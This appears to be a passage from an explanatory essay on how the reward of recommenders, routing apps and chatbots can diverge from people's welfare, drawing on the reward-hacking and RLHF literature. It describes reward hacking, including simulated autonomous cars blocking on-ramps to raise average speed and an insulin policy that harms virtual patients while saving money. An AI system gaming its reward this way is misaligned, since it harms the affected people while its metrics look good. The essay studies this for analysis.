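# When a decision system's reward and people's welfare diverge, and what monitoring can show

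## Sequential decision systems, their rewards and the people they affect

A sequential decision system acts repeatedly, and each action can change the situation in which it acts next. Examples include a video app that picks the next clip, software that tells a clinic's nurses which patients to phone this week, software that suggests a drug dose every few hours, and a chatbot composing its next reply. Engineers commonly give such a system a single number, the reward, at each step and search for the way of acting that makes the total as large as possible. The reward is a proxy for something people care about, and it can be a good or a poor one.

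Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this search. In it, a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and observing the reward that follows. The field's terms also apply to many systems that were not trained this way.

### The video app as a decision process

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary video app. When a user opens it, a clip starts to play. She can swipe to skip it, and if she watches to the end, another clip follows automatically. At each of these moments, the app has to select the next clip.

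The state is the situation at the moment of choice, which for the app is the record of clips the viewer has watched and skipped. The action is the next clip. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A programmer could write a policy by hand, such as showing recent clips on the topic the viewer has most often watched to the end, but viewers would tire of that topic and never see others. With reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies only a reward, such as the minutes watched of each clip. An algorithm then adjusts the policy by trial and error, mostly showing clips that have earned high rewards and occasionally trying something new.

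Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the general version in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At step t, the system is in state Sₜ and takes action Aₜ. One step later, it receives the reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A second set of probabilities describes how likely each next state and reward is, given the current state and action. These probabilities make the problem sequential, because an action can affect the states that follow. For example, showing a viewer a fifth crime clip tonight may change what they will be willing to watch tomorrow.

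A Markov decision process relies on the Markov property, a strong assumption that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A viewing history contains much less than that. For example, it omits whether the viewer has an exam in the morning, which affects both her next swipe and how much harm another hour of watching would do her.

### Discounting

The system maximises the expected value of a sum that runs into the future, the discounted return:

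Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

The designers choose a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how late it arrives. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such a system "myopic". As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones.

Suppose the app can open a session in two ways. A sensational clip holds the viewer for 10 minutes and the next clip holds her for 2, and then she closes the app. If the app opens with a quieter clip, she watches three clips for 6 minutes each. With γ = 0, the sensational opening has the higher return, 10 against 6. With γ = 0.9, the quieter opening has the higher return, 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26 against 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.55. The best policy therefore depends on γ even when the viewer, the clips and the definition of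 reward stay the same.

The discount factor γ also determines how much distant consequences count. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. If the steps are days and γ is 0.99, a reward that arrives a year from now has about 2.6 per cent of the weight of one that arrives tomorrow. Some designers stop the sum much sooner. *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for recommendation on large feed-based platforms, treats the choice of items as a decision process of this form and optimises engagement over a session. A sum that ends with the session leaves out later effects, such as a bad night's sleep.

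A high γ gives more weight to later reward. If the reward is watch time, that means later watch time, so a high γ does not imply concern for the viewer. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a recommender with a longer horizon could come to anticipate when users are about to log off and serve whatever keeps them from leaving.

### Systems that nobody trained by reinforcement learning

Many rankers use supervised learning instead. Engineers fit a model to past records to predict a label accurately, such as how long a given viewer will watch a given clip, and a fixed rule then shows the clip with the highest prediction. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a documentation scheme of that name, treats this as a special case of the same framework, in which the reward is accuracy and the horizon is one step.

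Retraining lengthens the horizon even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an app's viewers watch crime clips for 3.1 minutes on average and cooking clips for 3.0. The app shows the clips with the longest predicted viewing time, so nearly every slot goes to crime. By the end of the week, some viewers have developed a habit of watching crime clips and their average has risen to 3.4 minutes, while the records contain almost nothing new about cooking. On Monday the engineers retrain the model on those records, and crime moves further ahead. In the framework's terms, the state is the viewers' current tastes and the accumulated records, the action is that week's ranking, and the policy is the whole routine of retraining and showing the top prediction. The model may be accurate every week while viewers' tastes shift. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues,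 2023) cites work in which even simple predictive algorithms could, depending on the training procedure, shift users' interests rather than get better at predicting them.

The social network X released the code for its For You feed on January 20, 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. In a May 2026 version of the accompanying description, X explains that a model predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with each post, and that the post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, a post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.34 and ranks higher. Although X describes a predictor, the weights function much like a reward because they determine which reactions count and by how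 much.

A chatbot is also a sequential decision system. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the text the model generates, the user's reply updates the state, and a thumbs-up can serve as reward. A company runs the same reinforcement learning (RL) loop by hand when its engineers keep whichever model changes raise a chosen metric. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL".

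### Reward, aim, metric and welfare

People who ask what a system "optimises" may mean any of four things. The training reward is the number an algorithm uses to adjust the policy (or, in a supervised ranker, the prediction target and the weights on it). The stated aim is what the designers say the system is for. The watched metric is the figure operators look at when deciding whether to keep a change. Welfare is how well the affected people's lives go. Only the training reward acts directly on the policy during training.

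YouTube's history shows that the first three can change separately. In a 2021 post on its recommendation system, YouTube recounts that it first relied on clicks, found that people clicked on videos they did not then watch, and added watch time in 2012. Views, a prominent metric, immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company kept the change because it believed it was advancing its aim of giving viewers more value. Watch time also proved to be an imperfect measure. The engineer who wrote the post admits to having stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewers do not fill in a survey for every video, so another model predicts the answers they would have given.

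YouTube's current help page lists two goals for the algorithm: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. A predicted star rating for a video is closer to long-term satisfaction than a click is, but it only estimates how the viewer would rate that video. It doesn't cover her sleep, her friendships or what she would otherwise have done with the evening.

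The same layers appear, more formally stated, at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) write their ideal objective as a discounted sum in which the reward is 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set window, and 0 otherwise. Returns are too rare and too delayed to train on directly, so the engineers looked for behaviour within a session that predicted a change from at most one active day a week, two weeks running, to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4 per cent of the low-engagement users made that change. Saves and deep exploration of related images predicted it well, but shallow browsing did not once the engineers allowed for how much content each user had seen. The resulting training rewards credit a recommendation for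 actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots, and penalise it when the user opens an image and leaves it almost immediately.

Such rewards are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of what one cares about. Pinterest's engineers justify theirs partly on the grounds that longer sessions are associated with earlier return visits, a link they describe as "observational rather than causal". They evaluate the finished system with A/B tests, which are randomised trials that a company runs on its own users. A randomised trial assigns people to different policies by chance and compares the groups' average outcomes. Because chance alone determines who is in each group, a difference too large for luck to explain is evidence that the policy caused it.

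The tests at Pinterest showed gains in engagement and retention, which is good evidence that the new rewards bring people back. The paper calls its goal "long-term user value", but the ideal objective, the proxies and the retention figures all measure use. They don't show whether someone who now opens the app three days a week instead of one is better off.

Researchers can build that question into the measure. In work on recommender systems, "regret" usually means what the platform lost by making a recommendation that was not the best available. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) instead computes what the user lost by following the recommendation. Doing this for the video app requires an account of what counts as a loss to her.

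### What welfare consists in

Philosophers use "welfare" and "well-being" to mean how well a person's life is going for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three standard families.

Hedonists hold that a person's welfare consists in the balance of pleasure over pain in her experience. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked for the rest of her life. She could have the experience of writing a great novel without ever writing one. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake, and if they are right, something besides experience matters.

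Desire theorists hold that a person fares well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Their view rose with welfare economics because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas choices reveal preferences. It is attractive for the same reason to a company that logs every choice its users make. Experiments can also estimate how well people's preferences are satisfied. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* summarises a large field trial in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay. They found that personalised rankings produced substantial gains over a plain bestseller list, but that these gains were spread unevenly across people.

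Derek Parfit objects to the simple desire theory of welfare by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning. Going without it brings severe suffering, but the supply is free and endless. If welfare were just the sum of satisfied desires, starting on the drug would improve a life, because it adds a desire and its satisfaction every day. An app that creates a nightly urge to open it, and then satisfies the urge, is similar. Desire theorists can answer by giving priority to what a person wants for her life as a whole, or to what she would want if she were fully informed.

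According to the third view, objective list theory, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics call such theories elitist. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also raises the question of who gets to decide what goes on the list. Some defenders respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them.

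The three theories of welfare can disagree about what is best for a single viewer. A woman watches a video app for an hour every evening, whatever it shows. Under the first policy, it shows stand-up comedy, which she enjoys more than anything else on offer. Under the second, it shows all 900 episodes of a defunct game show. She finds them dull, but she has wanted for years to see every one, and on reflection she still does. Under the third, it shows lessons in her husband's first language. She neither enjoys the lessons nor asked for them, but after a year she can talk to his parents. A hedonist ranks the comedy first, a desire theorist chooses the game show, and an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge and friendship as goods chooses the lessons. She watches for 60 minutes a night under all three policies, so a system rewarded for watch time has no basis for choosing among them.

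The disagreement matters more for some outcomes than for others. An early death or lasting pain is bad for almost anyone on all three accounts, so a study that counts deaths does not have to choose between them. Studies of social media can seldom avoid that choice. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) finds conflicting evidence on how social media affects well-being, partly because studies use the term for different things, from self-esteem to social capital. It lists defining well-being, measuring it in a running product and optimising for it over months or years as open problems. A claim that a feed raised or lowered welfare is therefore of little use unless it specifies the outcome measured.

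### Who counts as affected

The people affected by a decision system are all those whose welfare its actions change, whether or not they use it. When the viewer watches the app in bed, the screen keeps her partner awake. Video makers notice which clips the system promotes and, as Gilbert and colleagues suggest for YouTube, may turn to outrage and conspiracy to win attention, which changes what everyone else can watch. In a clinic that can make only 100 calls a week, software that adds a patient to the full call list has to drop another. Chan and colleagues write of harms to "unconsidered stakeholders", and insist that responsibility for such harms stays with the humans who build and deploy the system.

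Road traffic is a clear example of reward and welfare diverging. Gilbert and colleagues mention Los Gatos, a Californian town whose suburban roads filled up because routing algorithms sent more cars down a predicted short cut than it could carry. In a hypothetical town like it, a routing app saves 1,000 drivers 4 minutes each, while 300 residents who have never installed it lose 20 minutes each getting out of their own streets. If the reward is users' time saved, it rises by 4,000 minutes, even though the town as a whole loses 2,000. If the residents lost only 10 minutes each, the town would gain 1,000 minutes overall, but those 300 people would still be worse off. Whether the drivers' gain makes up for that is a moral question that can't be answered by adding up minutes.

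The company's logs contain the 4,000 minutes but nothing about the residents. This raises the questions, for this app and every system of its kind, of when reward and welfare diverge and whether the records that operators keep over time could reveal a divergence.

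## What divergence is and the ways it arises

The company behind the routing app can calculate which of two ways of directing traffic saves its users more time, but calculating which one leaves the town better off also requires knowing how the residents fared. Reward and welfare diverge when the two calculations favour different policies. The divergence can be trivial, or it can leave people worse off than if nobody had built the system. Researchers often call the whole range reward hacking.

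### Three degrees of divergence

Let J(π) be the expected total reward under a policy π, and W(π) the expected total welfare of everyone the policy affects. Let π₀ be the baseline policy, such as the one previously in place.

In the weakest sense, reward and welfare diverge if they rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders:

J(π) > J(π′) but W(π) < W(π′)

In a stronger sense, they diverge if maximising the reward costs welfare. If πᴿ is the policy with the highest reward, the welfare loss is

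L = max W(π) − W(πᴿ)

where the maximum runs over all available policies, and there is a divergence whenever L is above zero. In the strongest sense, the reward-maximising policy leaves people worse off than the baseline did:

W(πᴿ) < W(π₀)

Here are four policies for a video app, with invented figures for the reward, which is daily watch time, and for viewers' welfare, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Policy | Minutes watched | Welfare |
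|---|---|---|
| Newest clips first (baseline) | 40 | 50 |
| Ranking by viewers' ratings | 50 | 60 |
| Ranking by predicted watch time | 60 | 55 |
| Predicted watch time, autoplay and late-night alerts | 70 | 45 |

Suppose the engineers have built only the first two policies. Ranking by ratings then scores highest on both reward and welfare, so the two do not diverge. Once the engineers can also rank by predicted watch time, that policy earns the highest reward, although ranking by ratings is better for viewers. The loss L is 60 − 55 = 5, but viewers still do better than at the baseline. With autoplay and alerts available, L grows to 15 and welfare falls 5 points below the baseline. The reward was minutes watched throughout, and only the set of available policies changed. A reward that has done no damage for years can therefore start doing damage when engineers improve the search for policies.

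A fall below the baseline implies a welfare loss if the baseline is still available. A welfare loss implies that the reward either ranks some pair of policies wrongly or ranks them equal. The reward ranks them equal in the case of the woman who watches for an hour whatever the app shows.

Most of the mathematical work compares a proxy with a "true reward", meaning whatever the designer wants. Applying this work to welfare means replacing the true reward with W. That usually requires assuming that welfare, like reward, is a sum of moment-by-moment contributions, an assumption not every philosopher would accept.

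### Four sources of divergence

A reward can leave out some of the people a system affects. The routing app's reward omits the residents' time, so it rises by the 4,000 minutes that users save even though the residents lose 6,000.

A reward can also omit things that matter to a person's welfare. Suppose a feed is rewarded for minutes watched, and a new version keeps a viewer watching for 30 minutes longer. Her welfare rises by 2 points from enjoyment and drops by 5 from lost sleep, so the reward increases by 30 while her welfare falls by 3 overall. Even the enjoyment is uncertain, since she may have kept watching on an impulse that she would disown on reflection.

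A reward can measure the right outcome for the right people but still diverge from their welfare because it covers too short a period. For example, software that assigns treatments for back pain might receive a reward for each pain-free day in the first week. Suppose rest and painkillers bring 5 pain-free days in that week and 8 in the following three weeks, while exercises bring 3 and then 16. The software receives a higher reward for assigning rest and painkillers, although exercises bring more pain-free days over the four weeks (19 against 13).

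Finally, a sum can hide who loses. Let the reward equal total welfare exactly. One policy gives each of 100 people 5 points. Another gives 90 of them 7 points and takes 10 points from each of the remaining 10, for a total of 530 against 500. By the definitions above nothing has diverged, because W is itself a sum, but ten people are worse off. (Whether the policy has harmed them depends on what harm is.)

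The remedies differ accordingly. Designers can add the residents' minutes to the reward, or extend the count to four weeks. More accurate measurement would not help the ten people, because the reward in their case is already accurate. All four examples also assume that people's wants are fixed, which is a poor assumption for a system that changes what its users want.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

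The clips with the highest predicted watch time rank there partly because their predictions were too high, so on average people watch them for less time than predicted (regressional). An increase from ten minutes of watching a day to forty may come with more enjoyment, but an increase from five hours to six does not (extremal). Contented viewers come back often, but bringing people back with an alert doesn't make them contented (causal). Once video makers know what the ranking rewards, some will manufacture it (adversarial).

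The regressional effect alone usually only shrinks the gain from selecting on a proxy. Selection can do worse, depending on how common very large errors in the proxy are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises a result for proxies that differ from the true goal by an error term. As very large errors become more common relative to very large values of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy first stops helping and then lowers the goal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for this last case, where raising the proxy lowers the true reward.

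### Rewards that omit something valuable

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the system's objective. They assume that more of any attribute is better, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that the system keeps increasing its objective for as long as it can. One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space.

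In an invented example, a chronological feed starts with scores of 1 on revenue, 1 on engagement quality, 7 on diversity and 7 on well-being, for a utility of 16, and no attribute can go below zero. The system maximises a proxy, revenue plus engagement quality. By the time all four attributes reach 5, the proxy has risen from 2 to 10 and utility from 16 to 20, its highest possible value. But the proxy can still rise, and at scores of 7, 7, 1 and 1 it reaches 14, while utility is back at 16. The last available step raises the proxy by 1 per cent, to 14.14, but takes diversity and well-being to zero and lowers utility by another 12 per cent.

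While an attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum, the system can always cut it a little and spend the freed resources on something the proxy includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem assumes that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible to achieve or undesirable, as happens with suitably diminishing returns. Under that assumption, fully optimising an incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

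That proviso matters because the floor at zero limits the damage in the worked example. Competition for resources matters too. A viewer's sleep competes with watch time for the same hours of the night, so a reward for watch time puts her sleep at risk. The app's designers can safely ignore the air quality in her town because it doesn't compete with watch time.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach a weaker conclusion from weaker assumptions. Their system divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers, and it acts partly on the evaluation and partly on the designer's real aim. They prove that the system puts no more effort into the uncovered qualities than the designer would ideally want, and typically less. This builds on a result that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved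 in 1991 for workers whose employers can measure only some of their tasks.

Suppose an evaluation covers only one of two equally important qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the evaluation and the aim have equal influence. The covered quality then gets 80 per cent of the effort instead of half, and total quality falls from 1.41 to 1.34, a loss of 5 per cent. Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They prove that some loss relative to the ideal is inevitable, but it can be small and need not take anyone below the baseline.

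### Why almost no simpler reward is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from welfare. They show that a reward simpler than welfare rarely meets this condition.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic (reward 1, value 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (reward 0, value 2). A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never gives the less valuable of two plans a higher reward, though it can give both the same reward.

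This guarantee holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, and it fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, every day, earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten earns less reward, 0.9, but is worth more, 1.9.

The general theorem has the same basis. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, so the reward function and the true reward are each a direction in the space of possible frequencies. If the two directions differ and policies can vary continuously, some small change of policy increases one reward and decreases the other. The only unhackable rewards are therefore those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that value all policies equally. Confining the search to policies that score nearly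 as high as possible, or that act almost deterministically, doesn't prevent this, because such policies can still vary continuously.

Skalse and colleagues show, however, that for any finite list of policies with different visit frequencies, there is always an unhackable reward that isn't just a copy of the true one. This is somewhat reassuring for a company choosing among five candidate rankings, but to recognise that reward, the company would need to know a good deal about how the five compare on welfare.

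The theorem covers only the weakest form of divergence, in which at least one pair of policies is misranked. A search may never come across that pair, or the difference between the two policies may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A reward counts as hackable even if it only undervalues a very good policy that the agent is unlikely to find. Their example is a dishwashing agent, which is unlikely to solve climate change while doing its job. As evidence of how often reward hacking occurs in practice, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

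### Proxies that correlate with the aim until a system maximises them

Designers adopt a proxy because it seems to track what they care about in the behaviour they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) accordingly define a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that occur under some base policy. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, which is the strongest of the three degrees of divergence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition of reward hacking is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

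Maximising a reward can lower welfare even when the two are highly correlated. Suppose that under the baseline, 495 of every 1,000 clips an app shows are solid, and people watch each for 6 minutes and gain 8 points of welfare. Another 495 are dull, with 2 minutes and 2 points. The remaining 10 are gripping and upsetting, with 6.5 minutes and 3 points. Across these clips, watch time and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, and average welfare is 4.98. If the app maximises watch time, it shows only the gripping clips, and average welfare drops to 3. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar two-point example, in which a reward that looks predictive in training lowers the rate at which people truly accept a system's output.

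Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much can go wrong. With W in place of the true reward, and with reward and welfare both averaged per step, it reads:

(W(π) − W(π₀)) / σ(W) ≥ (1/r) × [ (J(π) − J(π₀)) / σ(J) − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Here r is the correlation between welfare and reward, and σ(W) and σ(J) are their standard deviations, all under the baseline. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the baseline's. When the correlation is imperfect, the reward does not track part of welfare. A policy can lose much on that part only by concentrating on states and actions that were rare under the baseline, which makes χ² grow quickly.

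Showing only the gripping clips gives a χ² of 99, and the bound permits a fall of up to 1.99 points, almost exactly the fall that occurs. Showing only the solid clips gives a χ² of about 1, and the bound guarantees a gain of at least 2.4 points. The actual gain is 3.0 points, but watch time drops by half a minute per clip.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in simulations, three of which resemble real decision problems. In the traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward depends on total commuting time. Maximising average speed led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. In the pandemic simulation, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. In the glucose simulation, a policy doses insulin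 for virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracks their health, and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where values closer to zero are better. The penalty discourages departures from the base policy's states and actions, as measured by χ².

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
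|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |

In every case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy alone led to far less true reward than the base policy earned. Training with the penalty did better than the base policy each time. In the pandemic simulation, however, it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement, so a large welfare loss remained even though the result was above the baseline.

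The type of penalty matters for systems that act repeatedly. Chatbot developers commonly penalise individual choices that differ from the base policy's. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked harmless on that measure, but the small reductions accumulated and took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalties on individual choices brought no real improvement over the base policy in either the glucose or the pandemic simulation.

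These are simulations of problems already known to produce reward hacking, so they can't show how common it is. The penalised results use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and an operator who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. The true reward also isn't always a measure of welfare. It can include the political damage from a lockdown, which falls at least partly on politicians.

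Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend the approach by training against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their derivation also shows that, whatever the correlation, the base policy's records place no constraint on the true reward in situations that policy never reaches, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad.

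### When an imperfect reward is good enough

A practical engineer may reply that no reward is perfect and that a proxy only has to hold up under the amount of optimisation it will get. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that, in practice, some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a parallel argument from economics, that nobody can write a contract covering every eventuality but people use incomplete contracts anyway.

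The reply has mathematical support. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in reward outweighs the penalty for departing from the baseline, welfare has gone up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer another result, which relies on revising the objective. They show that a proxy made of the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource is safe for small changes, provided that the system wastes nothing. At the start of the recommender example, a unit of resource adds seven times as much utility when spent on revenue or engagement quality as on diversity or well-being, so the proxy is the right one. When all four are at 5, that advantage is gone, and the designer should stop or change the objective. Repeating this process yields steady gains if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

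*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that halts training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule prevented the fall in every test, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defend a version of the reply for very capable systems and add a warning. They calculate a minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences that a fixed objective must contain to be safe when an agent fully optimises it. This minimum grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to attain, because the objective then needs a long list of safe alternatives. They also prove that, under a weak condition, however little information the designer supplies, some objective optimised to some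 limited degree gives a better outcome than the starting point. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

The warning depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that optimising an arbitrary objective yields a value of about 0.01, that safety requires 0.5, and that no outcome is attainable in more than one environment in a million. The formula then requires about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, the size of a small file. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for their example of a coding agent by supposing that specifying one outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, though they partly relax this assumption. Goldilocks' Law establishes that a right amount of optimisation exists, but not what that amount is.

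The engineer's reply holds for a system that stays close to familiar behaviour and whose operators check welfare directly. To apply the bound, an operator has to know the correlation between reward and welfare under the baseline, which requires measuring welfare in at least a sample of the people affected. To revise an objective in time, someone has to notice that the omitted goods have become scarce. A company that has only ever recorded watch time doesn't know how watch time correlates with welfare, and can't tell which side of the peak it is on.

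### Losses that pooled preferences hide

A reward can diverge from people's welfare even when it is based on what they say they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of replies and the developer fits a single reward to everyone's answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe this reward as the utility function of a "mythical" user, and ask how well real users fare when a system serves that user.

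Suppose 60 people slightly prefer reply A, which is worth 0.6 to them, to reply B, which is worth 0.5. Another 40 people get 0 from A and 1 from B. Average utility is 0.36 if everyone gets A and 0.70 if everyone gets B. If people always choose the reply they like better, A wins 60 to 40, and the data don't show how strongly the minority prefers B.

Some inconsistency in people's choices helps. Gölz and colleagues assume that the chance of choosing a reply depends on how much better it is, and a parameter β sets how sharply that chance changes with the difference. At β = 5, the 60 people who slightly prefer A choose it only 62 per cent of the time, while the others almost always choose B, so B wins overall. At β = 50, the majority almost always choose A, and A wins again.

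Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. They prove that with one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. An alternative method that seeks a policy no rival would beat in a vote achieves this limit. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice this limit when β is high, and can grow exponentially with β if the developer requires the model to stay near its original behaviour. That requirement protects against a reward that fails in unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't correct one that has misjudged what people want in familiar cases.

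Averages do not show who loses. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine the effects on each person. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the options, and that the questions in training resemble those in use. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled answers has the same effect on people's expected welfare as one that answers each question by copying the choice of a randomly picked labeller.

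In the example, such a model gives reply A about 60 per cent of the time. Each member of the minority then gets 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 they would get from a coin toss. Each member of the majority gets 0.01 more than they would from a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these effects for real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people did worse under RLHF than they would have under random choice. The same was true under a lottery over individuals' ideal models, and even under the policy that maximised total welfare. That last policy's reward measured total welfare without error, so the losses came entirely from adding up welfare across people. In the kidney and food data, people differed mainly in the strength of their preferences, and much less in the direction.

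A designer can instead maximise total welfare subject to a floor under each person's welfare. Mathematically, this gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the chatbot data the floors worked, but they lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for this loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the floor. Their figures also rest on utilities inferred from choices, so a hedonist or an objective-list theorist could reject them as a measure of welfare.

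Serving different people differently can avoid some of these losses. If half of users value only one reply and half only the other, any single policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while a policy that gives each user the reply they value gives 1. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, designed a method that guarantees a level of welfare to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The best single policy for the worst-off group would have given that group 8 per cent more welfare than their method did on average, and 28 per cent more than the vote-based alternative to RLHF did. Personalisation is possible with coffee because people can drink different ones, but the drivers and residents in the routing example share the same streets, so it cannot give each group the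 traffic it would prefer.

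## Engagement as a reward: why use does not show benefit

In the coffee study, the researchers had ratings from the people who drank the coffee. A video app gets ratings for very few of its clips, but it logs everything its viewers watch. Companies therefore tend to reward their systems for engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, session length or days active. A maternal health programme does the same when it rewards its software each time mothers listen to its calls. Both assume that people benefit from what they use, and there is a reasonable argument for that assumption.

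### The argument from revealed preference

Economists often infer what people prefer from what they choose, and call this revealed preference. Applied to the video app, the argument has four premises:

1. A viewer who keeps watching could have stopped, so she has chosen to watch.
2. What she chooses is what she prefers.
3. Getting what she prefers is good for her.
4. If she watches more under one policy than under another, she prefers the policy under which she watches more.

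Together they imply that the policy with the most watching is the best one for viewers.

The argument is attractive because it puts the viewer's judgement ahead of an engineer's opinion about how she should spend her evening, and because the evidence takes almost no effort to collect. It is also often right. Someone who walks past two bakeries every Saturday to reach a third almost certainly prefers the third one's bread.

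Unlike walking to the bakery, though, watching the next clip takes no effort. With autoplay on, the clip starts unless the viewer prevents it, so the log can record a choice when she made no decision.

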